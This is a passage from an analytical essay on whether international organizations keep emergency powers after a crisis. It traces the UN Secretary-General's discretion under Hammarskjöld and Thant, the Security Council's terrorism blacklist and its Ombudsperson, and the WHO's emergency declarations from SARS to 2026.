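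States granted this discretion. When they reappointed Hammarskjöld in 1957, he told them that he would also act without instructions if necessary to fill a gap in the machinery for keeping the peace. He did so in July 1958, after the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal to strengthen a group of UN observers in Lebanon. He enlarged the group anyway and told the Council that he would accept the consequences if its members disapproved, but they let the decision stand.

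The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened, and the province of Katanga declared its secession. Hammarskjöld called the Security Council together on his own initiative, using Article 99 of the UN Charter. The Council, with Soviet support, authorized him to take "the necessary steps" to give the government military assistance. It set no time limit and did not say what he should do about Katanga. He eventually directed nearly 20,000 troops.

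Such a mandate could satisfy everyone only until Hammarskjöld had to use it. The Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, wanted the UN troops to end the secession by force. When Hammarskjöld refused, Lumumba turned to Moscow for help. In September the president dismissed Lumumba, and UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station, which hurt Lumumba more than his rivals. The Soviet Union concluded that the Secretary-General was working for the West.

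On 23 September 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the General Assembly that the post of Secretary-General should be replaced by a "troika" of one person each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. Each group would have had a say in every decision. The plan won little support outside the Soviet bloc. A few days earlier, the Assembly had voted 70 to 0, with eleven abstentions, for Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to continue his work in the Congo. The plan would also have needed a Charter amendment, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. This requirement made it hard to abolish the office, just as it makes it hard to expand the office's powers.

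The Soviet Union had more success by withholding money. In 1961 the Congo operation cost more than the UN's regular budget. The Soviet bloc and France refused to pay their shares, and the bloc had already refused to pay for the Suez force. The International Court of Justice advised in July 1962, by nine votes to five, that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organization, which the Assembly could divide among the members. The Soviet bloc and France still did not pay, whereas in the euro crisis courts helped to entrench emergency arrangements. Under the Charter, a member two years behind with its payments loses its vote in the Assembly. The United States threatened to apply this rule to the Soviet Union, and the Assembly avoided the question by holding almost no formal votes in its 1964 session. In August 1965 the United States dropped the threat but reserved the right to withhold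 payments itself.

### What U Thant could and could not do

Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on 18 September 1961 while trying to arrange a ceasefire in Katanga. His successor, U Thant of Burma, needed Soviet consent to be appointed and agreed to work with a group of principal advisers that included an American and a Soviet official. The Soviet Union stopped pressing for the troika.

Thant kept a good deal of freedom as a mediator. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he wrote to Khrushchev and Kennedy to propose a pause, without waiting for the Security Council to ask him. In 1970, at the request of Britain and Iran, he sent an envoy to find out whether the people of Bahrain wanted independence. Soviet diplomats complained that he should have gone to the Council first, but the Council unanimously endorsed the envoy's findings.

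Thant had much less discretion when troops were involved. He completed the Congo operation under firmer instructions from the Security Council than Hammarskjöld had started with, and Katanga's secession ended in January 1963. In March 1964 the Council sent a force to Cyprus, but authorized it for three months at a time and left the costs to the countries providing troops and to voluntary donors. Thant still appointed the commander and decided the size of the force after consulting the governments concerned, but he had to keep asking for money and renewals.

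Taken together, the three measures from the first section show a rollback between June 1960, the eve of the Congo crisis, and the middle of 1965. The Secretary-General's written powers had not changed. In practice, he could still offer himself as a mediator, but he could no longer expect an open-ended mandate for an army. His finances were worse because some members had shown that they could refuse to pay for operations they disliked and keep their votes.

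The result looks different if we start before Suez. By early October 1956 the Secretary-General had run observer missions but never an armed force. By late 1961 he was running two. Even the tightly controlled Cyprus mandate gave him a function that his office had lacked before 1956. Peacekeeping and good offices (mediation on the Secretary-General's own authority) both outlasted the crises in which Hammarskjöld developed them, and became settled practice without being written into the Charter.

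The case therefore supports the rollback view on the secretary-general's freedom and the ratchet view on the secretariat's tools. It also complicates the principal-agent account of who punishes the secretariat, because the members as a body never rebuked Hammarskjöld. A minority that included two permanent members of the Security Council imposed the limits by refusing to pay, much as Randall Stone's theory of informal control by leading states would suggest. Hammarskjöld might not have accepted those limits as readily as Thant did.

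In October 1973, after another war between Egypt and Israel, the Council created a second emergency force for Suez. All members shared its costs, as in 1956. But its mandate ran for six months, and the Secretary-General had to refer back to the Council anything that might affect the nature of the force.

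## The view that the outcome depends on conditions

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council used two emergency powers against terrorism. It made laws for every state, beginning with Resolution 1373, and greatly enlarged a blacklist of people and groups whose money all states had to freeze. It still has the power to make such laws, but by 2011 it had given an independent official a large say over who stayed on the blacklist. The United States and most of the other permanent members had wanted to keep both powers, so a general tendency for emergency powers to last, or to be rolled back, can't explain why the results differed.

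In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), Kreuder-Sonnen expects many emergency powers to last, but he also tries to explain which ones will not.

### Winning the argument

In Kreuder-Sonnen's view, those who gain from an emergency power and those who lose from it fight mainly with arguments. An international organization needs governments and the public to recognize its authority. If opponents convince enough of them that a power is illegitimate, the organization has to make concessions, even when the opponents don't have the votes to force it to.

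He calls this proportionality theory because both sides appeal to the same standard, which is also used in the ethics of war. People may accept a measure that would normally be wrong if it averts a greater harm, but only if it is necessary and effective and its costs are not excessive. Supporters of the power therefore stress the danger and the results, while opponents stress the costs.

*International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, his summary for the website E-International Relations, adds that the outcome of the dispute depends on whether conditions outside the debate make a claim believable, not on the speaker's eloquence or rank. Claims of necessity are more credible while people still see the crisis as intense and lasting. Claims that the power works need visible signs of success. Claims that the power does too much harm are strongest when it interferes with rights that nearly everyone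 thinks individuals should have, such as the right to a hearing before punishment, and weaker when it interferes only with the sovereignty of states.

The book applies the theory to six cases. Kreuder-Sonnen uses "rollback" for any outcome in which an organization has to accept new limits, even if it keeps the power.

| Emergency power | Outcome | Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council makes laws for all states | Ratchet | Lasting fear of terrorism made the laws seem necessary |
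| Security Council blacklists terror suspects | Rollback | Critics convinced others that the measures were excessive |
| EU bodies and governments set conditions for euro rescue loans | Ratchet | Supporters had better arguments and more institutional power |
| European Central Bank lends to euro governments by buying their debt | Ratchet | The bank could credibly argue that its measures were necessary and worked |
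| WHO responds to SARS in 2003 | Ratchet | The response seemed to have worked |
| WHO responds to pandemic influenza in 2009 | Rollback | The outbreak was mild, so the response looked excessive |

Kreuder-Sonnen tests his theory against two rivals, which explain outcomes by the power of the states involved and by the design of the institution. He concludes that his own theory does better, both within single cases and across them. But in four of the six cases, the ratchets, powerful states supported or at least tolerated the new authority, so a theory based purely on state power would also have predicted that it would last. He himself partly attributes the outcome of the euro loans to state power. The blacklists are a more useful test because the most powerful states did not get what they wanted.

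### A blacklist with no way off

The Security Council created the blacklist in 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks. A committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 1267 Committee after the resolution that set it up, decided whom to list. According to *The Security Council's Al Qaeda and Taliban Sanctions Regime* (2010), every UN member then had to freeze listed people's assets and stop them from travelling.

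The idea of sanctioning individuals arose because sanctions on the whole of Iraq in the 1990s had caused great suffering among ordinary people, and diplomats wanted a way to put pressure on leaders instead. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) explain in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* that the first individual listed was the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000. Officials assumed that the targets would be politically prominent people like him. A senior UN official recalled that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset."

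Due process means, roughly, that people learn what they are accused of, can respond, and can have somebody independent review the decision. After September 2001 the committee listed many more people, including private citizens. According to the Global Policy Forum, it at first gave no reasons for a listing and had no procedure for removing someone listed by mistake. In 2009 a Canadian judge heard the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen stranded in Sudan because he was on the list. The judge compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial* and, as FindLaw reports, called it "a denial of basic legal remedies".

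Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee had listed in October 2001, brought the most important lawsuit. The EU had frozen his assets under its own regulation, so he challenged that regulation in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court dismissed his case, because the UN Charter takes priority over states' other treaty obligations. But in 2008 the European Court of Justice decided that EU measures had to respect fundamental rights even when they carried out a Security Council decision. It gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. The EU sent Kadi more information about the reasons for his listing and listed him again, but he sued again and won.

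The court had no authority over the Security Council, but its judgment threatened the sanctions. If European governments had to choose between their own highest court and the Council, they might stop enforcing the list. Biersteker and van den Herik write that people feared at the time that other countries would then feel less bound by Council decisions.

### The concessions

The Council made a series of small concessions. From 2002, people on the list could ask their home government to take up their case with the government that had proposed the listing. This was little use to anyone whose government didn't want to help. In 2006 the Council created a Focal Point, an office in the UN secretariat to which people could apply directly. The office passed requests to the committee without judging their merits.

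In December 2009, after the Kadi judgment, Resolution 1904 created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who could meet people on the sanctions list, gather evidence and recommend whether to remove them. The Global Policy Forum describes more than a year of argument beforehand, in which Austria and Mexico wanted reform and the United States and Britain resisted it. When reform became unavoidable, the permanent members who disliked it insisted on the smallest package that would still look credible.

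The recommendations soon became close to binding. *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos 2013) explains that under Resolution 1989 of 2011, sanctions on a person end 60 days after the Ombudsperson recommends removal unless the committee decides by consensus to keep them. A single member, who could previously keep a name on the list, could now stop the committee from overruling the Ombudsperson. Biersteker and van den Herik found that the committee had never overruled a recommendation. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation. All fifteen Security Council members voted for Resolution 1989, and the American delegate said his government strongly supported it (UN Security Council 2011).

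The Council has less freedom than it had in 2002 but kept the power to blacklist people, so whether this counts as a rollback depends on what one compares. Ben Emmerson, the special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wrote in a United Nations report that the system had come to look more like permanent law enforcement than a temporary response to an imminent threat. He also thought the Ombudsperson's powers still fell short of minimum standards of due process. On the four-way scale from the first section, the result is closest to codification with new checks.

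### Did the critics persuade the Council or sue it?

The Council's law-making is a useful comparison with its blacklists because the same powerful states supported both. In the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540, these states argued that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction were the greatest danger to mankind and dismissed objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties". Their opponents defended the rights of states and found little support beyond the governments that already agreed with them. The dispute over the blacklists peaked from 2006 to 2012. Kreuder-Sonnen argues in a summary that public fear of terrorism had receded by then and that critics could point to individuals whom the Council had punished without a hearing.

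The level of fear and the kind of right at stake therefore both differed. Comparing the two powers over the same years partly separates their effects. Fear was also lower for Resolutions 1373 and 1540 between 2006 and 2012, yet the Council kept them in force without having to make comparable concessions. This suggests that fading fear was not enough by itself to force concessions and that the intrusion on individual rights mattered more.

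But it could have mattered for a different reason than Kreuder-Sonnen gives. A person with a frozen bank account can go to court, but a government that objects to a Security Council law can seldom find a court with jurisdiction. Perhaps the critics of the blacklists won because they had plaintiffs, and the Council gave in to keep its sanctions enforced rather than because anyone had persuaded it or its audience.

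The Council's other blacklists provide some evidence on this. People on its separate lists for armed conflicts and the spread of weapons can also lose access to their money and their right to travel. If the argument about individual rights had been decisive, they should have received similar protection. Their case may even have been stronger, since the public feared them less than it feared Al Qaeda. But the Council limited the Ombudsperson to the terrorism list, and Biersteker and van den Herik explain that this was meant to deal with the vast majority of the lawsuits. It also covered the longest list and avoided interfering with peace negotiations elsewhere. Lawsuits over the other lists increased between 2010 and 2017, and in 2024 the Council strengthened the Focal Point, which handles requests from people on them.

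This timing fits pressure from the courts better than persuasion alone. But the two explanations overlap, because judges also need to be convinced. An EU court had rejected Kadi's challenge in 2005, and in 2012, during the euro crisis, the Court of Justice upheld the euro rescue fund. The Court's willingness to intervene in 2008 may have depended on how severe the intrusion was and how much the sense of emergency had faded.

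In her contribution to the collection by Heupel and colleagues, Heupel counts only three subjects on which the Council had legislated by 2021: terrorism in general, weapons of mass destruction and foreign terrorist fighters. She concludes that governments accepted these particular uses of legislative power, but not necessarily a general right of the Council to make laws. She describes the result as a reservoir of emergency powers that the Council might draw on again if its permanent members agreed.

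### Can one predict the outcome?

Kreuder-Sonnen knew how all six cases had ended when he assessed them, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. If we know that an organization kept its power, it is easy to find supporters' arguments that seem convincing. A proper test of the theory would have to measure the conditions before the member states or the courts decided.

Some of these conditions can be measured. The text of a measure usually shows whose rights it affects. In his earlier article, Kreuder-Sonnen also distinguishes degrees of intrusion. The mildest emergency powers interfere only with procedural rights, such as a state's right to take part in making a rule. More severe ones suspend the substance of some rights, and the most extreme leave people with no legal protection. Opinion polls can show whether the public is still afraid. Success is harder to measure. If few people die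 after a strict response to an epidemic, the response may have worked, or the disease may never have been very dangerous.

The theory also lacks a clear prediction when the conditions point in different directions. If each of the three claims (that the power is necessary, that it works, and that its drawbacks are too great) is either credible or not, there are eight combinations. The prediction is obvious for the two in which everything favours one side. The other six require a judgment about which claim matters most, and the theory doesn't specify how to weigh them.

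The blacklists show both the use and the limits of such a prediction. In 2002 they already intruded severely on individual rights, but fear of terrorism was high, so the theory would have been little help in predicting what came next. By 2006 fear had fallen, and the theory would have suggested new restrictions two years before the European Court of Justice ruled for Kadi and three years before the Council created the Ombudsperson. Even then, we could not have used it to predict that the Council would keep the list and change the procedure.

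An organization can also influence the conditions after it takes the power. Heupel notes that the Council did not punish governments that deliberately failed to carry out Resolution 1540. This made it harder for those governments to argue that the resolution was excessive. A prediction based only on the resolution's text would have overestimated how intrusive it was in practice.

In her 2020 review of the book, Felicity Vabulas also objects that a power may outlast a crisis simply because governments have reformed inadequate procedures. Proportionality theory allows for this, since it predicts that powers that seem to work will survive. But her point means that a ratchet isn't necessarily a sign that states have lost control.

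Vabulas also suggests that the theory may reduce to the rule that small changes last and massive ones don't. The Security Council cases don't fit that rule very well. Resolution 1373 imposed duties on every government and lasted, whereas the Council had to limit how it treated a few hundred listed people and groups.

### Mad cow disease and the camps in Zaire

Conditions may also determine how much freedom a secretariat gets in the first place. A crisis might free the staff because there is no time to consult everyone, but it might also constrain them because presidents and prime ministers take over questions they would normally leave to officials. Both happened to some extent in the European Union's mad cow crisis.

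The mad cow crisis began on 20 March 1996, when the British government announced that the cattle disease was the likely cause of a fatal brain disease in ten people. Other countries stopped importing British beef within days. On 27 March the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned Britain from exporting beef anywhere in the world. The Commission had to act fast and had scientific committees to advise it, but the issue was highly political. Britain retaliated by blocking EU decisions that needed unanimity, until the heads of government agreed in June on a plan to lift the ban gradually.

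A secretariat can have a good deal of autonomy in a crisis simply because its member states want to stay out of it. In the refugee crisis in Africa's Great Lakes region, more than a million Rwandans fled to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1994. Soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the Rwandan genocide controlled many of the camps and used them as bases. The High Commissioner for Refugees, Sadako Ogata, asked for an international force to separate these men from the refugees. Because governments would not send one, she had her agency, UNHCR, pay Zairian soldiers to keep order in 1995, which was a bold step for a humanitarian organization.

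If secretariat staff gain autonomy mainly because there is no time to consult governments, they should lose much of it after the crisis, since time pressure is one of the first things to disappear. Technical expertise lasts longer, so a secretariat that gained autonomy because it knew more than governments did may keep more of it.

### Where the views part

The ratchet, rollback and conditional views make different predictions about an organization that goes through several crises. If the ratchet view is right, its secretariat should enter each crisis with more discretion than it had before the last one. If member states usually take discretion back, the secretariat's discretion should return to about the same level each time. On Kreuder-Sonnen's account, it should rise after a crisis in which the response seemed justified and fall after one in which it did not. The WHO is a good test case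 because he finds both outcomes there within a few years. Studying a single organization also avoids many of the differences that make it hard to compare, say, a health agency with a central bank.

The views also differ on who holds the discretion. Kreuder-Sonnen distinguishes powerful states that act through a body of governments, staff who pursue their organization's own interests, and staff who carry out the wishes of powerful states. A secretariat clearly gains autonomy only in the second situation. In the blacklist case, the emergency power belonged to a committee of fifteen governments, and the Ombudsperson, whose job was to check that power, gained independence. The rollback of the committee's power thus gave more influence to an official who represented none of its member states.

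Finally, they disagree about whether the famous cases are typical. Four of the six emergency powers in Kreuder-Sonnen's book ended in a ratchet, but he again chose organizations that had taken such powers, so the book leaves out crises in which an organization did nothing unusual. Vabulas calls for a larger set of cases, including some in which organizations could have used such powers but did not. In their reply in the collection by Heupel and colleagues, Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White accept that some crises weaken international organizations from the start, such as the European migration crisis of 2015 and the first months of Covid-19, when many governments acted alone.

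## Does discretion last in one organization? The WHO since 2003

In a series of epidemics since 2003, the WHO's Director-General has had to decide whether an outbreak was dangerous enough to warn the whole world, knowing that a warning can ruin a country's tourist season and that silence can let a disease spread. After each crisis, one can check how the WHO's written powers, behaviour and funding changed, if at all.

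### The rules before SARS

The International Health Regulations of 1969, which bound member states, covered a short list of diseases that by 2003 had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, explain that the secretariat could issue recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak. Governments often kept quiet because they feared for their trade or prestige, so each in effect had a veto over any international response.

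In the 1990s the secretariat found a way around this veto. New communication technology let doctors and private networks report outbreaks directly, and the WHO began to use their reports unofficially in its alert network. In 1995 the Assembly had also asked for the Regulations to be revised, and the secretariat proposed extending them to every "public health emergency of international concern". But negotiators could not agree on how to define an emergency in advance, because the next one might come from an unknown disease. Their attempts to specify what the WHO could recommend also remained vague, and by 2002 they had made little progress.

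### What Brundtland did in 2003

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to about thirty countries. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. On 12 March 2003 the secretariat, under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, issued a global alert. In April it advised travellers to postpone inessential trips to Hong Kong and several parts of mainland China. Brundtland also said publicly that China should have let the WHO help sooner, although the organization did not normally criticize its members. SARS was not on the list of diseases in the Regulations, and member states had never given the WHO a mandate to issue travel warnings.

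On 23 April the WHO added Toronto and said the advice would stand for at least three weeks. Canadian politicians were furious, and Ontario's health minister led a delegation to Geneva. The WHO withdrew the advice within a week. It explained that SARS had stopped spreading in the wider community, and Canada had promised to screen departing passengers, so the protest may not have been decisive. But when a second cluster of cases appeared in Toronto in May, the WHO did not renew the warning.

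Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen note that the affected governments complained in public but worked hard to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. The warnings thus changed what governments did, even though they were non-binding recommendations.

Scholars disagree about how far Brundtland overstepped. Cortell and Peterson treat her response as a clear case of agency slack, while others regard it as a narrow transgression. Adam Kamradt-Scott argued in 2007 that it may even have been lawful, if one reads the WHO's constitution in light of its purpose. Within weeks, the member states retroactively approved much of what she had done. In May 2003 the Assembly asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account and to alert the world to serious threats after informing the government concerned, though it also wanted governments to have a say in the criteria for future alerts.

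Brundtland had less to fear from angry governments than most executive heads did, because she had announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term. She left office in July 2003.

### What the 2005 Regulations gave and took

The Assembly adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and they entered into force in 2007. The regulations made several of the secretariat's improvised powers permanent, but attached a condition to each.

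| Before SARS | Under the 2005 Regulations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO could officially respond only to outbreaks that governments reported | It can use reports from other sources | It must first ask the government concerned to verify them |
| The rules covered three diseases | The Director-General can declare an emergency over any event that threatens international health | The Director-General must consult the affected state and an expert committee |
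| Travel warnings had no basis in the rules | The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, including on travel | They are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed |

SARS did not cause all of these changes. The WHO was already using unofficial reports, and the secretariat had proposed the wider coverage before the outbreak. The crisis seems to have mattered most for the question of how to define an emergency. Negotiators had failed to write a definition that would identify emergencies in advance, but during SARS the secretariat recognized one without a definition and was apparently right. The new Regulations contain general criteria but leave the final decision to the Director-General. After about seven years of slow talks, member states finished the revision in two more. Without SARS, they might eventually have agreed on a similar text, but it would probably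 have given the Director-General less discretion.

The secretariat gained a lot from the new Regulations relative to the 1969 rules, but compared with what Brundtland did in 2003, they look more like a bargain, in which the secretariat agreed to follow a procedure in return for a legal basis. Brundtland did not have to consult an emergency committee, and her advice had no expiry date. The new text also does not give a Director-General the right to criticize a government publicly, as she criticized China.

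Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think this bargain strongly favored the Director-General. The Director-General chooses the members of the Emergency Committee from a roster of experts and can ignore their advice. In 2011, Kamradt-Scott considered the duty to consult the committee and the affected states a significant check. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen reply that it is a very weak one at best.

The text alone can't settle this, because an adviser without a vote may still have a lot of power over an official who is afraid to contradict experts in public. If Kamradt-Scott is right, we should expect Directors-General to follow the committee even when they would rather not. Until 2022, every Director-General followed it.

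### Swine flu and the backlash

Director-General Margaret Chan was the first to use the new powers. On 25 April 2009 she declared an emergency over swine flu, a new strain of influenza that had broken out in Mexico. She acted on the advice of an Emergency Committee. The WHO kept its members anonymous, apart from the chair, and said this would protect them from outside pressure.

On 11 June Chan also declared a pandemic. Until early May, the WHO's website had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The secretariat then removed this criterion without public discussion, so that only geographical spread counted. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the outbreak was no more severe than seasonal flu, and Chan could declare a pandemic only because of the new definition.

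The declaration was not binding, but it cost governments a lot of money. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, and eleven of these contracts took effect automatically. Governments had to pay for large stocks they never used. In a survey, 17 of 27 European governments ranked the WHO's alert second among their reasons for buying vaccines, after scientific assessments, which the WHO may also have influenced.

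Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen see swine flu as an example of an "emergency trap". Once an organization has emergency powers, it can declare the next emergency more easily. It also has more reason to do so, because its officials gain authority by declaring one and will take the blame if they ignore a real danger. On this view, SARS led to the WHO's emergency powers, which then helped turn a mild outbreak into a global emergency.

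In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which has no authority over the WHO, held a public inquiry and sharply criticized the WHO's secrecy. When the WHO published the names of the committee's members that August, journalists found that many had close ties to pharmaceutical companies. A review committee, whose members Chan had appointed under the Regulations, found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, and it accepted that the new definition matched what the WHO had always intended. But it criticized the WHO's secrecy and handling of conflicts of interest. The World Health Assembly endorsed the review committee's findings and asked Chan to report on the reforms.

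Kreuder-Sonnen counts this as a rollback in his summary on E-International Relations, but the WHO's written powers changed very little. The Director-General could still declare an emergency on the same terms. The WHO began to publish the names of committee members, and in 2013 it issued new influenza guidance advising governments to base their plans on their own risk assessments, which made the WHO's pandemic alert less of a trigger for national spending.

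The WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises also fell by about half between 2012–13 and 2014–15. The main causes were the financial crisis and donors' greater interest in chronic diseases, so the cut is poor evidence that governments were punishing the WHO for its handling of swine flu. Chan had the same legal powers in 2014 as in 2009, but the cut left her with fewer staff to act on her warnings.

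### Ebola in 2014: a power left unused

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and the disease soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not convene the Emergency Committee until August and declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

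Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June. They worried that it would anger African governments, hurt their economies, or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The memory of 2009 may have added to their caution, though this is hard to prove.

The delay counts against a simple version of the emergency trap, because the WHO waited even though it had the power to act, a real emergency and a strong institutional interest in being seen to lead. It also held ten meetings of an Emergency Committee on MERS, another new respiratory disease, between 2013 and 2015 without ever declaring an emergency.

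The WHO's structure may partly explain what happened in 2014. Its six regional offices have their own directors, whom the governments of each region in effect choose, and the Director-General could not simply order the African office to treat Ebola as a crisis. Erin Graham, whom Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen cite, argues that this kind of fragmentation limits member states' control over the WHO. It seems to limit the Director-General's control as well. A regional director who resists headquarters may be acting independently of the member states as a whole while staying close to the governments of one region. Treating the WHO secretariat as having a single level of autonomy can therefore be misleading.

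The member states responded to the delay by strengthening the secretariat. In 2015 they created a Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which the Director-General can spend without waiting for donors to respond to an appeal. The fund had a target of US$100 million, and donors had given or pledged US$33.7 million by November 2016, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. In 2016 the member states approved a new emergencies programme, overseen by an independent committee, to bring headquarters, regional offices and country offices under one line of management.

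This sequence fits poorly with the three views in the earlier sections. All three begin with an executive head who used extra discretion in a crisis, but in 2014 the secretariat gained resources because its head had used too little discretion.

### Recommendations that outlived their limit

Chan had declared another emergency in May 2014, over the international spread of polio. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration. For polio, that limit fell in May 2015. The WHO was still renewing its polio recommendations in 2025, and its COVID-19 recommendations also ran well past theirs.

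Renewal thus became routine, and the written expiry date, meant as a check, did not stop the temporary polio recommendations from lasting more than a decade. The committee met before each renewal and published its reasons. Few governments seem to have minded, perhaps because the recommendations mostly concern the vaccination of travellers from affected countries and impose little on anybody else.

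### Waiting for the committee, 2019 and 2020

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian foreign minister, succeeded Chan in 2017. In his first years he treated the committee's advice as if it were binding. An Ebola epidemic began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, and by June 2019 it had killed at least 1,346 people and crossed into Uganda. The committee declined for the third time to recommend declaring an emergency. Its acting chair said there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration but potentially a lot to lose. Tedros accepted the committee's advice, according to allAfrica's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response* (2019), although critics, including the head of the research charity Wellcome, thought a declaration would have been justified. He declared an emergency in July, after the committee changed its mind.

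Tedros followed the same procedure with COVID-19. The committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. He waited until the committee met again on 30 January and agreed that it was, then declared the emergency that day.

COVID-19 was a far greater danger than SARS, but Tedros used less discretion in its first weeks than Brundtland had in 2003. He advised against restrictions on travel and trade, which many governments imposed anyway. He also publicly praised China for its openness, although some of his officials complained privately that it was slow to share data. He may have judged that the WHO would lose its access to China if he criticized the country publicly. Two of Brundtland's boldest acts, warning against travel to particular places and publicly rebuking a powerful member, did not become the WHO's normal practice. The Regulations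 still allow the WHO to recommend travel restrictions, but in later emergencies it has mostly discouraged them.

### Mpox, 2022: overruling the experts

In 2022 mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, spread to dozens of countries where it had been rare. In June most members of the Emergency Committee thought it was not an international emergency, and Tedros accepted their view. The committee met again in July and still could not agree. Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it, but he declared an emergency anyway on 23 July.

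This was the first time a Director-General had gone ahead without the committee's support. It shows that the Director-General had the final say in practice as well as in law, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen had argued. But it doesn't make Kamradt-Scott wrong about the previous thirteen years, when the committee's view had decided the outcome every time.

Member states were about to negotiate amendments to the Regulations and could have required the committee's consent for future declarations, but they did not. Although this change would have needed broad agreement, the governments that disliked the mpox decision evidently did not care enough to make it a condition of the new text.

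### The amendments of 2024

The United States had started these negotiations with a package of proposals in January 2022. In 2021, an independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf had recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. Member states and groups of states submitted more than 300 amendments, some of which would have changed the Regulations substantially.

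The Assembly adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it entered into force on 19 September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, through the same procedure as an ordinary emergency. The WHO also has new duties to help countries obtain vaccines and other health products. But member states adopted neither of the panel's two recommendations, and they rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. They also set up a committee of governments to discuss how the Regulations are working. The committee cannot punish anyone, but it gives member states more time to question the secretariat than the few hours the Assembly can spare each year.

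Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggested in 2014 that one body should decide whether there is an emergency and another should decide how to respond. This separation is an old principle in writing about national emergency powers, because it stops officials from triggering their own emergency powers. The amendments left both decisions with the Director-General.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, so the new rules do not bind them. Seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they first needed parliamentary approval and would withdraw their rejections afterwards. The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, which had proposed the revision. Their objections seem to have been political and mostly about national sovereignty. It is unclear what legal effect a Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency will have for the states that reject that category.

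### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It relies on the Director-General's declarations under the Regulations, so one official's decision would automatically have legal consequences for the governments that join. But the negotiators included a clause stating that nothing in the treaty lets the secretariat order travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The clause took nothing away, because the WHO did not already have these powers, but it suggests how nervous governments had become about the WHO having them.

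The treaty has not yet added to the Director-General's powers, because it cannot open for signature until member states agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Rich and developing countries disagree about the terms. Member states had hoped to finish the annex in May 2026, but WHO (2026) reported in July that they needed more time. In early November, Tedros was still urging them to complete the treaty, according to Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026).

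### More authority and less money

The WHO's finances improved at first after COVID-19. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their compulsory dues in stages until these covered half of the core budget, compared with about a sixth of the total in 2020–21. This matters for autonomy because dues come without instructions, whereas donors usually decide how the WHO may spend their voluntary contributions. The Assembly raised the dues by 20 per cent in 2023 and again in 2025. The core budget also grew from about US$3.8 billion in 2020–21 to about US$5.0 billion in 2024–25.

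On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump gave a year's notice that the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, would withdraw. His order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 as one reason. Argentina followed. The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our ‘dangerous’ times* (2026) reported in May that the WHO had confirmed neither withdrawal. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave provided it paid what it owed, but it had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about US$260 million.

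The same report quotes the Swiss health minister, who told the Assembly that the budget had fallen by around 21 per cent and that the WHO had cut hundreds of jobs. The 21 per cent appears to be the gap between the US$5.3 billion that the secretariat first proposed for 2026–27 and the US$4.2 billion that the Assembly approved. The cut from the previous budget was closer to 15 per cent. The new budget is slightly larger than the 2020–21 budget in cash terms, but smaller after inflation.

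The WHO did gain powers while losing resources in 2025, when the new alert level came into force during the job cuts, but this is less true of the whole period since 2019. It is also unclear how much of the funding cut was a response to the secretariat's conduct. The American government says it withdrew partly because of how the WHO handled COVID-19. But several other donors were reducing foreign aid generally, and would probably have cut their WHO funding however it had behaved.

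The United States could not repeal the Director-General's power to declare emergencies, but it could stop its payments and leave the WHO with fewer people to respond to emergencies.

### Ebola in 2026: declaring first and consulting afterwards

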